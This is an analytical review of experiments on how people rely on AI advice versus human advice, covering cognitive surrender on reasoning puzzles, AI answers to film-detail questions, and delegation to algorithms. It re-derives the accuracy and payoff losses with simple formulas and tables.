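*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School, used seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which suggests a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

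In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could also consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked. For each question, the computer randomly chose a hidden instruction that made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Whether the chatbot was right therefore did not depend on how hard the question was or who was asking.

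People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Participants with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% right when it was set to give the wrong one. Setting the chatbot to give wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points compared with working alone. This average includes the almost half of questions on which participants never opened the chat. If an unopened chat makes no difference, the wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the questions where participants opened it.

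Participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Like Voorter's measure of advice-taking, the 79.8% includes people who would have given the same answer anyway, but the 14-point drop in accuracy does not. There were probably many such people, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the tempting one.

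Because Shaw and Nave randomised right and wrong answers, their results also show roughly what a better or worse chatbot would do. If it is right in a share q of cases, then

accuracy with the chatbot = 31.5% + q × 39.5 points

This equals the unaided accuracy of 45.8% when q is about 36%. In the experiment q was about 50%, which gives an accuracy of 51%. A chatbot that was wrong half the time therefore still helped a little on average. One reason is that participants who consulted it rejected 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones. Confidence rose by more than accuracy, averaging 77 out of 100 for participants with the chatbot and 65 for people working alone.

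The second experiment, with 485 people, tested whether time pressure makes these losses worse. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed question, which served as the unaided benchmark. A limit of 30 seconds per question lowered accuracy by about the same amount with and without the chatbot, from 51.9% to 38.9% with it and from 46.9% to 32.6% without it. Among hurried participants who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 71.3% when the chatbot was correct, which more than made up for the time limit, but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

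In the third experiment, with 450 people, half of the participants earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. Their accuracy compared with the other half was:

| Correct answers | Chatbot unavailable | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

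Bonuses and feedback together raised the share of wrong chatbot answers that participants rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduces cognitive surrender, which is right if the measure is how often people follow wrong answers. But the accuracy lost to a wrong chatbot, compared with working alone, did not shrink. It was 12 points without the bonus and feedback and 19 points with them, because they improved unaided answers more than answers given with a wrong chatbot. The difference could be noise, since each person answered only one question without the chatbot. At 20 cents a question, the 19-point loss comes to about 4 cents, not counting the lottery.

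### Film details that the AI got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave the answer blank or write "I don't know".

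The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. They used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which answered almost every question wrong. In the first experiment, participants could ask the live model each question. In the next three, those who asked saw one of three answers the researchers had recorded, and in the fifth a recorded answer appeared automatically.

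According to The Next Web's article *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to AI reduced accuracy from 27% to 9%, raised confidence from 30% to 76% and cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. All three pairs of numbers are in the paper, but they come from different groups of participants. The accuracy figures, 27.5% and 9.2%, pool participants from several experiments who earned no bonus for accuracy. The confidence figures also come from participants without a bonus, in the only experiment that measured confidence. The figures for "I don't know" answers come from the second experiment alone, which had the largest drop of the five experiments.

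The full results are less uniform:

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, no bonus | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Second, no bonus | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third, no bonus | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, bonus | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no bonus | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, bonus | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
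| Fifth, no bonus | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, bonus | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People without AI declined to answer far less often in the third experiment than in the other experiments, possibly because rating their confidence after every question encouraged them to guess. In every row, though, access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. The effect was just as large in the fifth experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, so having to ask for the advice made little difference.

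The bonus rule makes it possible to work out what the wrong answers cost. Participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so that

expected pay per question = 10 cents × (share correct − share wrong)

In the fourth experiment, people without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly, declined 41% and got 32% wrong, losing an average of half a cent per question. With AI, they got 16% right and 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents. AI access therefore cost them 5.5 cents per question, or 33 cents over the six questions, when the study's flat fee was 30 pence.

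On balance, 33 answers in every hundred went from "I don't know" to wrong, at 10 cents each, and 11 went from right to wrong, at 20 cents each. The first change accounts for 3.3 of the 5.5 cents lost per answer, but it doesn't affect the number of correct answers. Researchers who forced everyone to answer would have missed this loss, because they could not have seen who would have declined. People without AI also guessed too much. Under this rule, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%, and anyone who declined all six questions would have earned more than the average participant in every group.

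In the fourth experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, the bonus raised "I don't know" answers by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it. The difference was not significant, though the researchers had expected AI to weaken the bonus's effect. The bonus also made people ask the AI about fewer questions, 4.5 of the six instead of 5.3, and they gave more correct answers as a result.

### Why the film result is not an average cost of using AI

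Following an AI is usually sensible, so Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI gets wrong. When an AI's answers are good, it is hard to say whether someone who stops thinking for themselves has made a mistake or saved time. If nearly all the answers are wrong, anyone who follows them does worse than someone who sticks to a correct answer or declines to answer. The design therefore shows clearly how far people rely on an AI when it fails.

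The researchers also argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This is less convincing, because participants didn't know that the questions had been picked to defeat the AI. Someone who doesn't know what colour the turtle is in an Italian cartoon, and who thinks the AI is right about most films, should give its answer. That decision is reasonable given what the person knows, but it loses them money because of the researchers' choice of questions.

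A belief that AI is usually right about these films would be fairly accurate for newer models. In July 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same six questions. By the paper's list of acceptable answers, the first two got five of the six right. All three missed the hardest question, about the car that a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

Without bonuses, access to the AI reduced correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so about two in three people who would have been right gave a wrong answer instead. If participants adopted the AI's answer two-thirds of the time, whether or not it was right, and otherwise answered as they would have alone, an AI that got five of the six questions right would raise their accuracy to roughly 65%, more than twice what it was without AI. Under the same assumption, access would reduce correct answers only if the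 AI were right less than 27.5% of the time.

How much using AI raises or lowers people's accuracy on average depends on how often it is wrong about the questions they actually bring to it. Researchers can't estimate that rate from questions chosen because the AI answered them wrongly.

### Detecting machine-written text with advice from ChatGPT or other students

An experiment at the University of Osaka did include human advisers. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each a human had written. Ten articles were written entirely by humans, ten were written entirely by GPT-2, an early language model, and ten began with human-written text and continued with machine-written text.

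After each first estimate, the student saw advice and gave a second estimate. For 45 students, the advice was an estimate GPT-4 had made before the experiment, and for the other 42 it was another participant's first estimate. Students had a reason to take every estimate seriously because the computer drew one of each student's 60 estimates for payment, at 2,300 yen minus 0.3 yen times the squared error, or nothing if the error was very large.

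| | Advice from ChatGPT | Advice from another student |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first estimate | 0.703 | 0.713 |
| Accuracy of the advice | 0.721 | 0.719 |
| Weight of advice | 0.592 | 0.326 |
| Accuracy of final estimate | 0.734 | 0.727 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a fraction of 100 points, and always answering 50 would have scored 0.603. The students gave ChatGPT's advice nearly twice as much weight as another student's, but ended up only 0.7 points more accurate. The gap is statistically significant in a rank test but not in most regressions. The gap would be worth about 11 yen to someone with an average error.

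The large difference in reliance had little effect on accuracy because both advisers were about as good as the students. If the errors were independent, the best weight for such an adviser would be about 0.5. Students gave ChatGPT's advice slightly more weight than that and peer advice much less, so they lost more accuracy by relying too little on other students than by relying too much on ChatGPT.

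Fu and Hanaki also found that poor advice was less likely to lead to an improvement when it came from ChatGPT than when it came from a student, while good advice was more likely to. Giving ChatGPT's advice more weight should produce both effects. If GPT-4 had been much worse at this task, the same students would have lost more accuracy with its advice than with their peers' advice.

In 2025, Fu and Hanaki repeated the ChatGPT condition with new students and added advice from two human sources, 11 linguists and students from the earlier sessions. The new participants gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.551, ChatGPT's 0.505 and the earlier students' 0.322. So whether people appear to trust an AI more than a human depends on which human it is compared with. The linguists had the best credentials but were probably not the best advisers. Their advice was the least accurate, at 0.692 compared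 with 0.722 for ChatGPT, although the researchers hadn't paid them for accuracy and warn against comparing the two directly.

### Real or synthetic faces

Unlike the Osaka study, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) gave both groups the same advice and changed only its label. The researchers showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them photographs of real people and half computer-generated, and asked which was which. Each face came with a prediction, attributed to a human for some participants and to an AI for the others. The researchers had made up all the predictions, and half were wrong. Every participant received £5 however well they did.

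Participants were right on 67% of faces when the guidance was labeled as human and 66% when it was labeled as AI. The difference is not significant, and its confidence interval runs from 3 points worse to 1 point better for the AI group. The two groups agreed with the guidance about equally often, on an average of 46.9 of the 80 faces with the human label and 48.4 with the AI label.

Pearson and colleagues compare both groups with unaided people in an earlier study, who were 67% accurate, and find no significant difference. This would mean that the bad guidance did not reduce accuracy. But the 67% benchmark is probably too low, because the researchers used only faces that at least 64% of people had classified correctly. According to their own table, the earlier participants were right about 71% of the time on those faces.

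The results can be used to check this. Let h be a person's accuracy alone and f the share of faces on which they simply adopt the guidance. Then

accuracy with correct guidance = f + (1 − f) × h

accuracy with wrong guidance = (1 − f) × h

and subtracting the second from the first leaves f. The AI group was right on 76% of faces with correct guidance and 55% with wrong guidance, so f is 21%. In the human group the figures were 76% and 58%, and f is 17% before rounding. In both groups, h then comes out at about 70%, close to the 71% in the table. The guidance therefore cost about 4 points with the AI label and 3.5 with the human label. Nearly all the damage came from taking advice that was wrong half the time, whoever it supposedly came from.

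The same calculation casts doubt on Pearson and colleagues' more reassuring conclusion that people used the guidance strategically. They infer this because participants agreed with correct guidance on 30.3 out of 40 faces and with wrong guidance on only 17.3. But someone who is right 70% of the time and ignores the guidance would agree with it on 28 faces when it was correct and 12 when it was wrong. Compared with that, the guidance added about 2 agreements when it was correct and 5 when it was wrong, which is what would happen if people adopted it on about a fifth of faces without being able to tell when it was right.

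Pearson and colleagues leave the comparison between the two groups out of their abstract. They emphasize instead that participants with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones if they had received AI guidance, while trust in other people had no such effect in the human group. They suggest that AI guidance "may be uniquely placed to engender biases". This is weak evidence of a harm specific to AI, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the researchers used different questionnaires to measure attitudes to AI and to people.

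### A gap that existed before the advice

An older experiment seems to show that an AI label on advice causes a much larger loss of accuracy. Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022), in *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, gave 154 people 18 puzzles in which they had to find a word that links several others. Participants answered, saw advice and answered again. One group read that the advice came from an algorithm, and the other that it was the consensus of other people.

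People in the algorithm group changed their answers 31% of the time, compared with 18% in the crowd group, and felt more confident afterwards. Their final answers were correct 66.5% of the time, compared with 79.7% in the crowd group. At first glance, this looks like a source effect of −13 points, larger than any in Osaka or in the face experiment.

The published counts point to a different explanation, which is that the algorithm group was less accurate from the start. Calculated from those counts, accuracy before any advice was about 59% in the algorithm group and 73% in the crowd group. Advice then raised accuracy by roughly 8 points in the algorithm group and 7 in the crowd group, so the algorithm's advice helped at least as much as the crowd's. The algorithm group also had more wrong answers to change, which explains much of the difference between 31% and 18%. Among people whose first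 answer was wrong, about 68% of the algorithm group and 60% of the crowd group changed it.

The gap at the start may be chance, or people who expected help from an algorithm may have tried less hard on their first answers. In the second case, some of the loss would come from the source after all, but the data don't show which explanation is right. Recording first answers at least reveals the problem, whereas comparing only final answers would have meant attributing all 13 points to the algorithm.

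### What a missing human group leaves open

Shaw and Nave's participants lost 14 points to a wrong chatbot, but how many of those points they would have lost to a wrong person is unknown. To get a sense of the possible range, suppose that the loss is proportional to how much people rely on the adviser, and borrow the ratio of human to AI reliance from the experiments that had both:

| Person who gives the wrong answer | Reliance on the person as a share of reliance on AI | Loss with the person | Source effect on accuracy |
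|---|---|---|---|
| Another student, as in Osaka | 55% | 7.9 points | −6.4 points |
| An unnamed human, as in the face experiment | 82% | 11.7 points | −2.6 points |
| A linguist, as in Osaka in 2025 | 109% | 15.6 points | +1.3 points |

These are not estimates for the reasoning puzzles, because the tasks are different and the face experiment found no significant difference in reliance between the groups. They show that the same 14-point loss could occur whether an AI is much more harmful than a person, a little more harmful or slightly less harmful. The same applies to the film questions, since people who hear a confident wrong answer from a friend who has seen the film may also stop saying "I don't know".

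The closest thing to the missing comparison is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026). Participants discussed science, logic and probability questions with an adviser assigned to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. An AI that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded people 48% of the time when they never learned the correct answers, and 21% of the time when they learned the correct answer after each conversation.

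In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones, and participants learned the correct answer each time. They sided with the AI 83% of the time and with the person 65%. These percentages combine true and false answers, but across the experiments advisers were only slightly more persuasive when they argued for the true answer, so the AI's advantage probably extends to wrong answers. The advisers wrote their own arguments, as in the experiment with investment funds, so participants may have sided with the AI more often because it argued better or because they gave more credit to an AI.

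To separate those two explanations, researchers need to show people the same wrong answers under two labels, AI and human. The film study already had three recorded wrong answers to each question, so it needed only one more group, told that the answers came from a person who had seen the film.

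## Losses from relying too little: delegated decisions and a bank's customers

In the film experiments, where nearly every AI answer was wrong, participants lost almost nothing by ignoring the AI. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) studied the opposite case, where the help is better than the participant. They ran two laboratory experiments with real money at stake, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Each participant stated how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent.

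Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the person, even when they knew that these agents performed better than they did. If the experiment had included only the AI, the result would have looked like algorithm aversion. But participants were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person, so if the two agents were equally good, participants lost more by refusing the person than by refusing the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that people mainly dislike giving up the decision, whether to a person or an AI.

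### What keeping control is worth

The same economists, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), had already proposed a way to measure that dislike in money. *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms* varied how much money people gained or lost by ceding control to an algorithm and observed when they were willing to do so.

As an invented example, suppose that a participant is right 60% of the time and the algorithm 75%. The participant's own correct answers always pay 100 pence, while the algorithm's pay more with each offer. Keeping the decision earns the participant 60 pence on average. Handing it over earns the same when the algorithm's correct answers pay 80 pence, because 0.75 × 80 = 60. Someone who cares only about money hands over the decision whenever they pay more than that. Someone who waits until they pay 100 pence turns down an average of nearly 75 pence to earn 60, so control seems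 to be worth about 15 pence a question to them.

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found that telling participants how well the algorithm performed led more of them to rely on it when giving up control cost more than keeping it, but they still used it less than they should have. Not knowing the algorithm's quality therefore explains some, but not all, of the refusal to use it.

Overconfidence could explain the rest without a preference for control. In the example, a participant who wrongly believed they were right 75% of the time would also demand 100 pence. Among the studies in Irlenbusch's survey, Dargnies and colleagues (2026) found that managers often didn't delegate hiring decisions to a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their recruiting skill, and that showing them their errors led them to delegate more. Jung and Seiter (2021) found that time pressure made people less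 confident in their own forecasts and more willing to rely on an algorithm.

An experiment by Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2025) offers a way to tell the two explanations apart. Participants solved tasks and chose whether their pay would depend on their own answer, on their partner's answer, or on a lottery that picked one of the two with equal odds. They preferred their own answer to their partner's, as people usually do, but not to the lottery. People who overrate their own answers should still prefer them to the lottery, though only half as strongly as to the partner's answers. That this preference disappeared suggests that people object at least partly to depending on one particular person. This might also be why participants in Berlin found it easier to delegate to an AI than to a human.

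In other experiments, reported in *On the economic value of decision rights*, Meemann found that participants valued the right to decide for its own sake, beyond the money it could bring them. The size of this extra value depended on the stakes, the risk and whether they faced gains or losses. *Self-choice preference* (2021) reports that people delegate too little regardless of their sense of control, so the term "preference for control" may be too narrow to describe their reluctance.

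If control really is worth 15 pence to someone, refusing a better agent costs them money but doesn't leave them worse off by their own standards. The refusal still counts as underreliance here because reliance is judged by the expected result, but calling it irrational would go too far. Refusing can even be prudent at work. Irlenbusch cites Allen and Choudhury (2022), who found that experienced workers were more averse to algorithms because they felt more accountable for the possible consequences of bad advice.

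In a market experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants could let a self-learning algorithm price their goods. Between 45% and 86% did so, and significantly more did when they could override it. The algorithm could keep prices high without any explicit agreement between sellers, but prices were lower than when humans competed without it, so the sellers probably earned less by using it.

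This arrangement seems popular outside the laboratory. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, and many wanted the AI to do most of the work while a person kept some oversight or the final say.

### Algorithms and human fund managers

When Holzmeister and colleagues (2023) let clients choose whether to delegate their investment decisions, the clients favoured an algorithm over finance professionals. Among the professionals, clients preferred those whose pay rose with the client's earnings to those on a fixed fee.

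Irlenbusch describes a similar result by Germann and Merkle (2023), who found no general aversion to algorithms among investors choosing where to delegate. Investors cared more about returns than about whether a person or an algorithm earned them. But they were slow to move to the better algorithm because they had trouble telling skill from luck.

A fair-minded investor would take longer to recognize the better manager when returns are noisier. Suppose an algorithm beats a human manager by an average of one percentage point per period, and the gap has a standard deviation of five points from period to period. After ten periods, the algorithm's total return is still behind the human's in about 26% of cases, and after 40 periods in about 10%. An investor who follows the better record will therefore quite often stay with the human manager, even without any prejudice against machines.

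Participants in cooperation games chased results in the same way. *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, an article from the research centre RC Trust, reports that they were more likely to delegate again after delegating had earned them more money, and less likely after playing for themselves had. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference for control, but it fits a preference that money can outweigh. It also means that early luck can set a person's habits for some time.

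### Leaving a moral choice to a machine

People tend to object when others let a machine make a moral decision. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked whether people still object when the decision is their own. Participants chose between two real donations: $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would provide a mosquito net for one child, or $7 to Helen Keller International, which would provide vitamin A for seven children. The malaria donation was the default. The researchers carried out the choice for one participant in ten.

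Participants could make the decision themselves or delegate it, some to another participant and the others to an AI. Those who delegated would not learn what the delegate had chosen. The first study had 800 participants, mostly students. Of those who could delegate to an AI, 17% did, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to a person.

Hüholt and Szech explain this largely by a wish to get rid of responsibility, but the reasons students wrote down only partly fit that explanation. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% wrote that it would make a better decision and 19% that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 4% expected a better decision and 44% wanted to hand over responsibility. Because many more students delegated to the AI, the number who gave responsibility as their reason was similar, about 13 with the AI and 12 with a person. Thirty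 students expected the AI to decide better and only one expected this of a fellow participant, a difference that accounts for about 70% of the AI's lead in delegations.

The researchers had told them nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on the answers of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated the same sort of people the other group had rarely delegated to.

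A second study, with representative samples of about 900 Germans and 3,900 Americans, compared real donations with hypothetical ones, which carry less responsibility:

| Share who delegated | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
| To an AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| To another participant | 15.9% | 20.7% |

If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should delegate more when the donation is real. Delegation to the AI did rise by about four points, but delegation to a person fell by about five, which Hüholt and Szech had not expected. More than half of the widening of the gap between the two therefore comes from people who would let a stranger decide about an imaginary donation but not a real one.

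Participants also rated how well AI can make moral decisions. When they could delegate to an AI, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 for a real donation and 2.63 for a hypothetical one. When they could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as self-persuasion, in which people who want to avoid a decision convince themselves to think well of the AI that could make it for them. Random assignment rules out that one group liked AI more to begin with. The difference is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and even the highest average is below the middle of the scale.

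None of this behaviour causes a measurable loss, because neither donation is the correct one. The loss may fall on others when a person's own interest conflicts with theirs. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, found that many participants thought an AI could take on moral responsibility, and that those who delegated to it pursued their own interests more assertively and felt less of a moral burden.

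### Guessing what the AI would choose

Someone who hands a decision to an AI has to guess what the AI will do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested how well people guess. Participants made choices about risk, waiting for a reward, sharing with others and games of strategy, with money at stake. They then predicted what a chatbot would choose for a human user in the same problems, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

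In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection. Participants also tended to predict that the AI would choose what they had chosen, which is self-projection. Participants with more experience of AI were no less prone to either kind of projection.

Other participants, who predicted humans' choices instead, projected their own tastes about as strongly. Their predictions were more accurate, though, because other people resemble them more than GPT-4o does. The same bias therefore misleads people more when the delegate is an AI.

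To work out what such beliefs do to delegation, He and colleagues built a model. In a simplified form, let b be how far the AI's choice lies from the average person's ideal and θ how far a particular user's ideal lies from that average. The loss from a choice is the square of its distance from what the user wants, so

real loss from delegating = (b − θ)²

loss that the user expects = (r × b − (1 − ρ) × θ)²

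A user with correct beliefs has r = 1 and ρ = 0. Anthropomorphic projection lowers r, so the user notices only part of the AI's bias. Self-projection raises ρ, so the user imagines the AI shares some of their unusual tastes. In an invented example, r and ρ are both one half, and deciding alone gives the user a loss of 4, counting effort and mistakes.

| The AI and the user | Real loss from delegating | Expected loss | What the user does | Loss suffered |
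|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI off by 5, typical user | 25 | 6.25 | decides alone | 4 |
| AI off by 3, typical user | 9 | 2.25 | delegates | 9 |
| Unbiased AI, user's tastes off by 3 | 9 | 2.25 | delegates | 9 |
| Unbiased AI, user's tastes off by 5 | 25 | 6.25 | decides alone | 4 |

Improving the AI from the first row to the second more than doubles the typical user's loss, because the user now relies on the AI even though it isn't good enough to justify that. The user with the most unusual tastes does better than the one with mildly unusual tastes, because only the first can tell that the AI is unsuitable. He and colleagues prove that both results can occur in the fuller model, where users can also pay to learn more about the problem before deciding.

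The experiment measured beliefs, and the losses come from the model. The size of those losses today is uncertain because GPT-4o is an old system and later ones may make choices closer to what people expect. He and colleagues think self-projection will last longer, because people with different tastes can't all be right about what the same AI will do. Newer models can still choose very differently from people, as ChatGPT-5.5 did in Maier and colleagues' donation experiment.

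Misperception of this kind leads people to delegate too much, whereas a taste for control leads them to delegate too little. The Berlin experiments measured the net effect of everything that influences the decision, and there overconfidence or a taste for control outweighed the misperception. Participants also knew how well the agents performed, so they had less to guess.

### A savings bank's customers

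Most of these participants dealt with an AI on a laboratory computer or a website. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied the question in the branches of one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering a new product that would let customers invest in personal loans.

The researchers trained a machine-learning model to recommend which loans to invest in, then showed its advice to the bank's own advisers, who had the final say over what to recommend. The advisers changed the advice significantly, but its average quality did not fall. By contrast, in a study of teacher recruitment in Ghana by Awuah and colleagues (2026), cited by Irlenbusch, full automation did better than human evaluators with AI help, because the evaluators ignored the AI's recommendations.

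In the second stage, customers visiting a branch received money to invest. For each loan, they made a first decision and judged the risk, saw advice, and then made a final decision. One group got advice from the AI alone. Another got advice from a banker working with the AI, and the customers knew this. A third group got the same advice as the second but believed it came from a human, with no mention of AI.

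Customers of a real bank followed advice from the banker and the AI together more closely than advice from the AI alone, and the difference was larger for riskier loans. Those advised by both also ended up with more money. Customers who received only the AI's advice relied on it too little and gave up part of what it could have earned them.

The third group's results help to explain why. Its advice came without the machine, yet there was no significant difference between how closely it and the second group followed their advice. This suggests that admiration for the combination of banker and machine was not what persuaded customers. Mentioning an AI did not put them off as long as a banker was involved. In a further online experiment, Yang and colleagues found no sign that people thought the joint advice was better, but people trusted it more on an emotional level, particularly when the investment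 felt uncertain.

Yang and colleagues interpret this with a theory of persuasion in which people can weigh the content of a message (the central route) or respond to cues such as the warmth of its source (the peripheral route). Cues matter more when people are more uncertain, which would explain why the banker's involvement mattered more for risky loans.

The comparison between the AI's advice and the joint advice is harder to interpret than the one between the two labels, because the bankers had changed what the advice recommended. Customers may have followed the joint advice more closely partly because it was closer to what they already wanted. A group that received the bankers' version under the AI's name would have shown whether this was so, but the researchers decided against including one because hiding the bankers' part could have been unethical.

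In the fund experiment, by contrast, chatbots influenced investors more than human advisers did. The chatbots could answer an investor's questions and argue for their recommendation, while the bank's model gave recommendations without a conversation. The bank's customers were also in their own branch, where a banker's advice probably carries more weight than a stranger's on a website.

European law on AI requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, mostly so that they can catch errors. In this bank, human involvement helped by making customers more willing to take the advice, which was no better on average. This helps only while the advice is good. Yang and colleagues note that a human's final say can reduce customers' aversion to algorithmic advice "for better or worse". If a bank's model favoured the loans most profitable to the bank and its advisers let that pass, the same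 emotional trust would probably lead customers to follow the bad advice more closely too.

### Opposite errors from the same person

Irlenbusch treats relying too much and relying too little as one problem, a mismatch between how much people rely on an AI and what it can do. The same person can make both errors.

Suppose a participant answers 60% of questions correctly, earns 100 pence for each correct answer, believes that AI systems are right about 70% of the time, and values keeping control at 15 pence a question. In one experiment, researchers offer this person advice from an AI that is right only 40% of the time, without disclosing its accuracy. Taking advice doesn't mean giving up control, so the participant compares 70% with 60% and follows the AI on every question. They earn 40 pence a question on average instead of 60, and the researchers report a loss of 20 pence a question from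 overreliance.

In another experiment, researchers truthfully tell a participant that an AI is right 70% of the time and offer to let it decide. Delegating would earn the participant 10 pence more a question but take away control they value at 15 pence. They keep the decision and earn 60 pence a question instead of 70, which the researchers report as 10 pence of underreliance. The participant's beliefs and tastes are the same in both experiments, which differ in how good the AI is, what the participant knows about it and whether they can reject its answers.

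Each experiment could also reveal only one kind of error, because people lose nothing by ignoring advice that is always worse than their own judgement, or by delegating to an agent that is always better. Chevrier and colleagues' participants lost money by following a poor algorithm more than an equally poor person. The Berlin participants had the same leaning towards AI, but it should have saved them money because they were more willing to delegate to a superior AI than to a superior person.

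People can rely on help both too much and too little in the same task if the help is good on some questions and poor on others. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes radiologists who were no more accurate on average when they read chest X-rays with help from an AI than without it. The help made them more accurate when the AI's predictions were confident, particularly when it confidently predicted a negative, and less accurate when its predictions were uncertain.

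The researcher attributes this to two biases. The radiologists gave the AI's assessment too little weight, which is underreliance. They also counted some of the evidence twice because they forgot that the AI's assessment was based on the same X-ray as theirs. Suppose a disease is as likely as not before anyone examines the X-ray, and the radiologist and the AI each put the odds at 2 to 1 based on the same shadow. Treating the two assessments as independent gives odds of 4 to 1, but the shadow supports only 2 to 1.

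Choosing which questions to hand over is hard for a related reason. Fügener and colleagues (2022), whose work Irlenbusch summarises, found that people and an AI together could beat the AI alone when the AI decided which tasks to pass to the person. When people decided what to pass to the AI, they struggled because they couldn't tell which tasks were difficult for them. Someone who can't tell delegates easy questions they would have got right and keeps hard ones they will get wrong, so they lose money on both, even though their overall delegation rate can look sensible.

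## Design choices that reveal or hide a loss

The experiments described so far differ in almost every part of their design, and the design determines which losses an experiment can detect. The main ones compare as follows:

| Study | Task | Right decision | Human source | Same content from both sources | Pay | Unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klingbeil and colleagues | Keep money or send it to a stranger | Not known in advance | Expert | Yes, by the 2023 description | Money from the game | Own and partner's income |
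| Chevrier and colleagues | Predictions | Matches the outcome | Human adviser | Yes | Depends on results | Share of expected earnings |
| Hanaki and colleagues | Forecasting share prices | Close to the actual price | Analysts or students | No | Points for accuracy, minus the price of advice | Points |
| Greubel and colleagues | Choosing between two index funds | The fund that always pays more | Lay people or financial advisers | No | Value of the chosen fund | Wrong choices, or pence |
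| Shaw and Nave | Reasoning puzzles | One correct answer | None | – | Bonus for half of one experiment | Accuracy |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Details in films | One correct answer | None | – | Flat fee, plus a bonus for some | Accuracy, or cents |
| Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf | Hiring and forecasting | Delegate to the better agent | Human agent | Delegation, so no advice | Depends on results | Earnings given up |
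| Yang and colleagues | Investing in loans | The higher return | Banker working with an AI | Only between two of the three groups | Money to invest | Investment return |

Only Chevrier and colleagues' experiment combines a human adviser, identical advice from both sources and predictions that researchers can score, so it best isolates how the source of advice affects losses. The other designs lack one of these features, usually in exchange for another benefit. For example, Greubel and colleagues let their chatbots answer investors' questions, so the chatbots and the people could not give identical advice.

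### Pay and the effort of checking

Checking an AI's answer takes effort, and someone who earns little for being right may sensibly skip it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this with a simple model. A person working alone is right with probability h and the AI with probability a. A correct answer earns r, a wrong one costs c, and solving the problem takes effort worth e. Accepting the AI's answer is the better deal if

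a ≥ h − e / (r + c)

Suppose the effort of answering without the AI is worth 2 pence, or 12 seconds of work at £6 an hour, and a correct answer earns 10 pence and a wrong one nothing. The effort is then worth 0.2 of the reward, so a person who would be right 75% of the time alone should accept answers from any AI that is right at least 55% of the time. If a correct answer earned £10, the AI would have to be right at least 74.8% of the time.

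An experiment with small stakes can record overreliance in people who have correctly decided that checking isn't worth their time. This could apply to several of the main experiments. An investor in the fund experiment could gain at most 9 pence from careful arithmetic, and a correct answer in the film experiments earned 10 cents. People with more to lose would probably check more, so these losses may not grow in proportion to the stakes.

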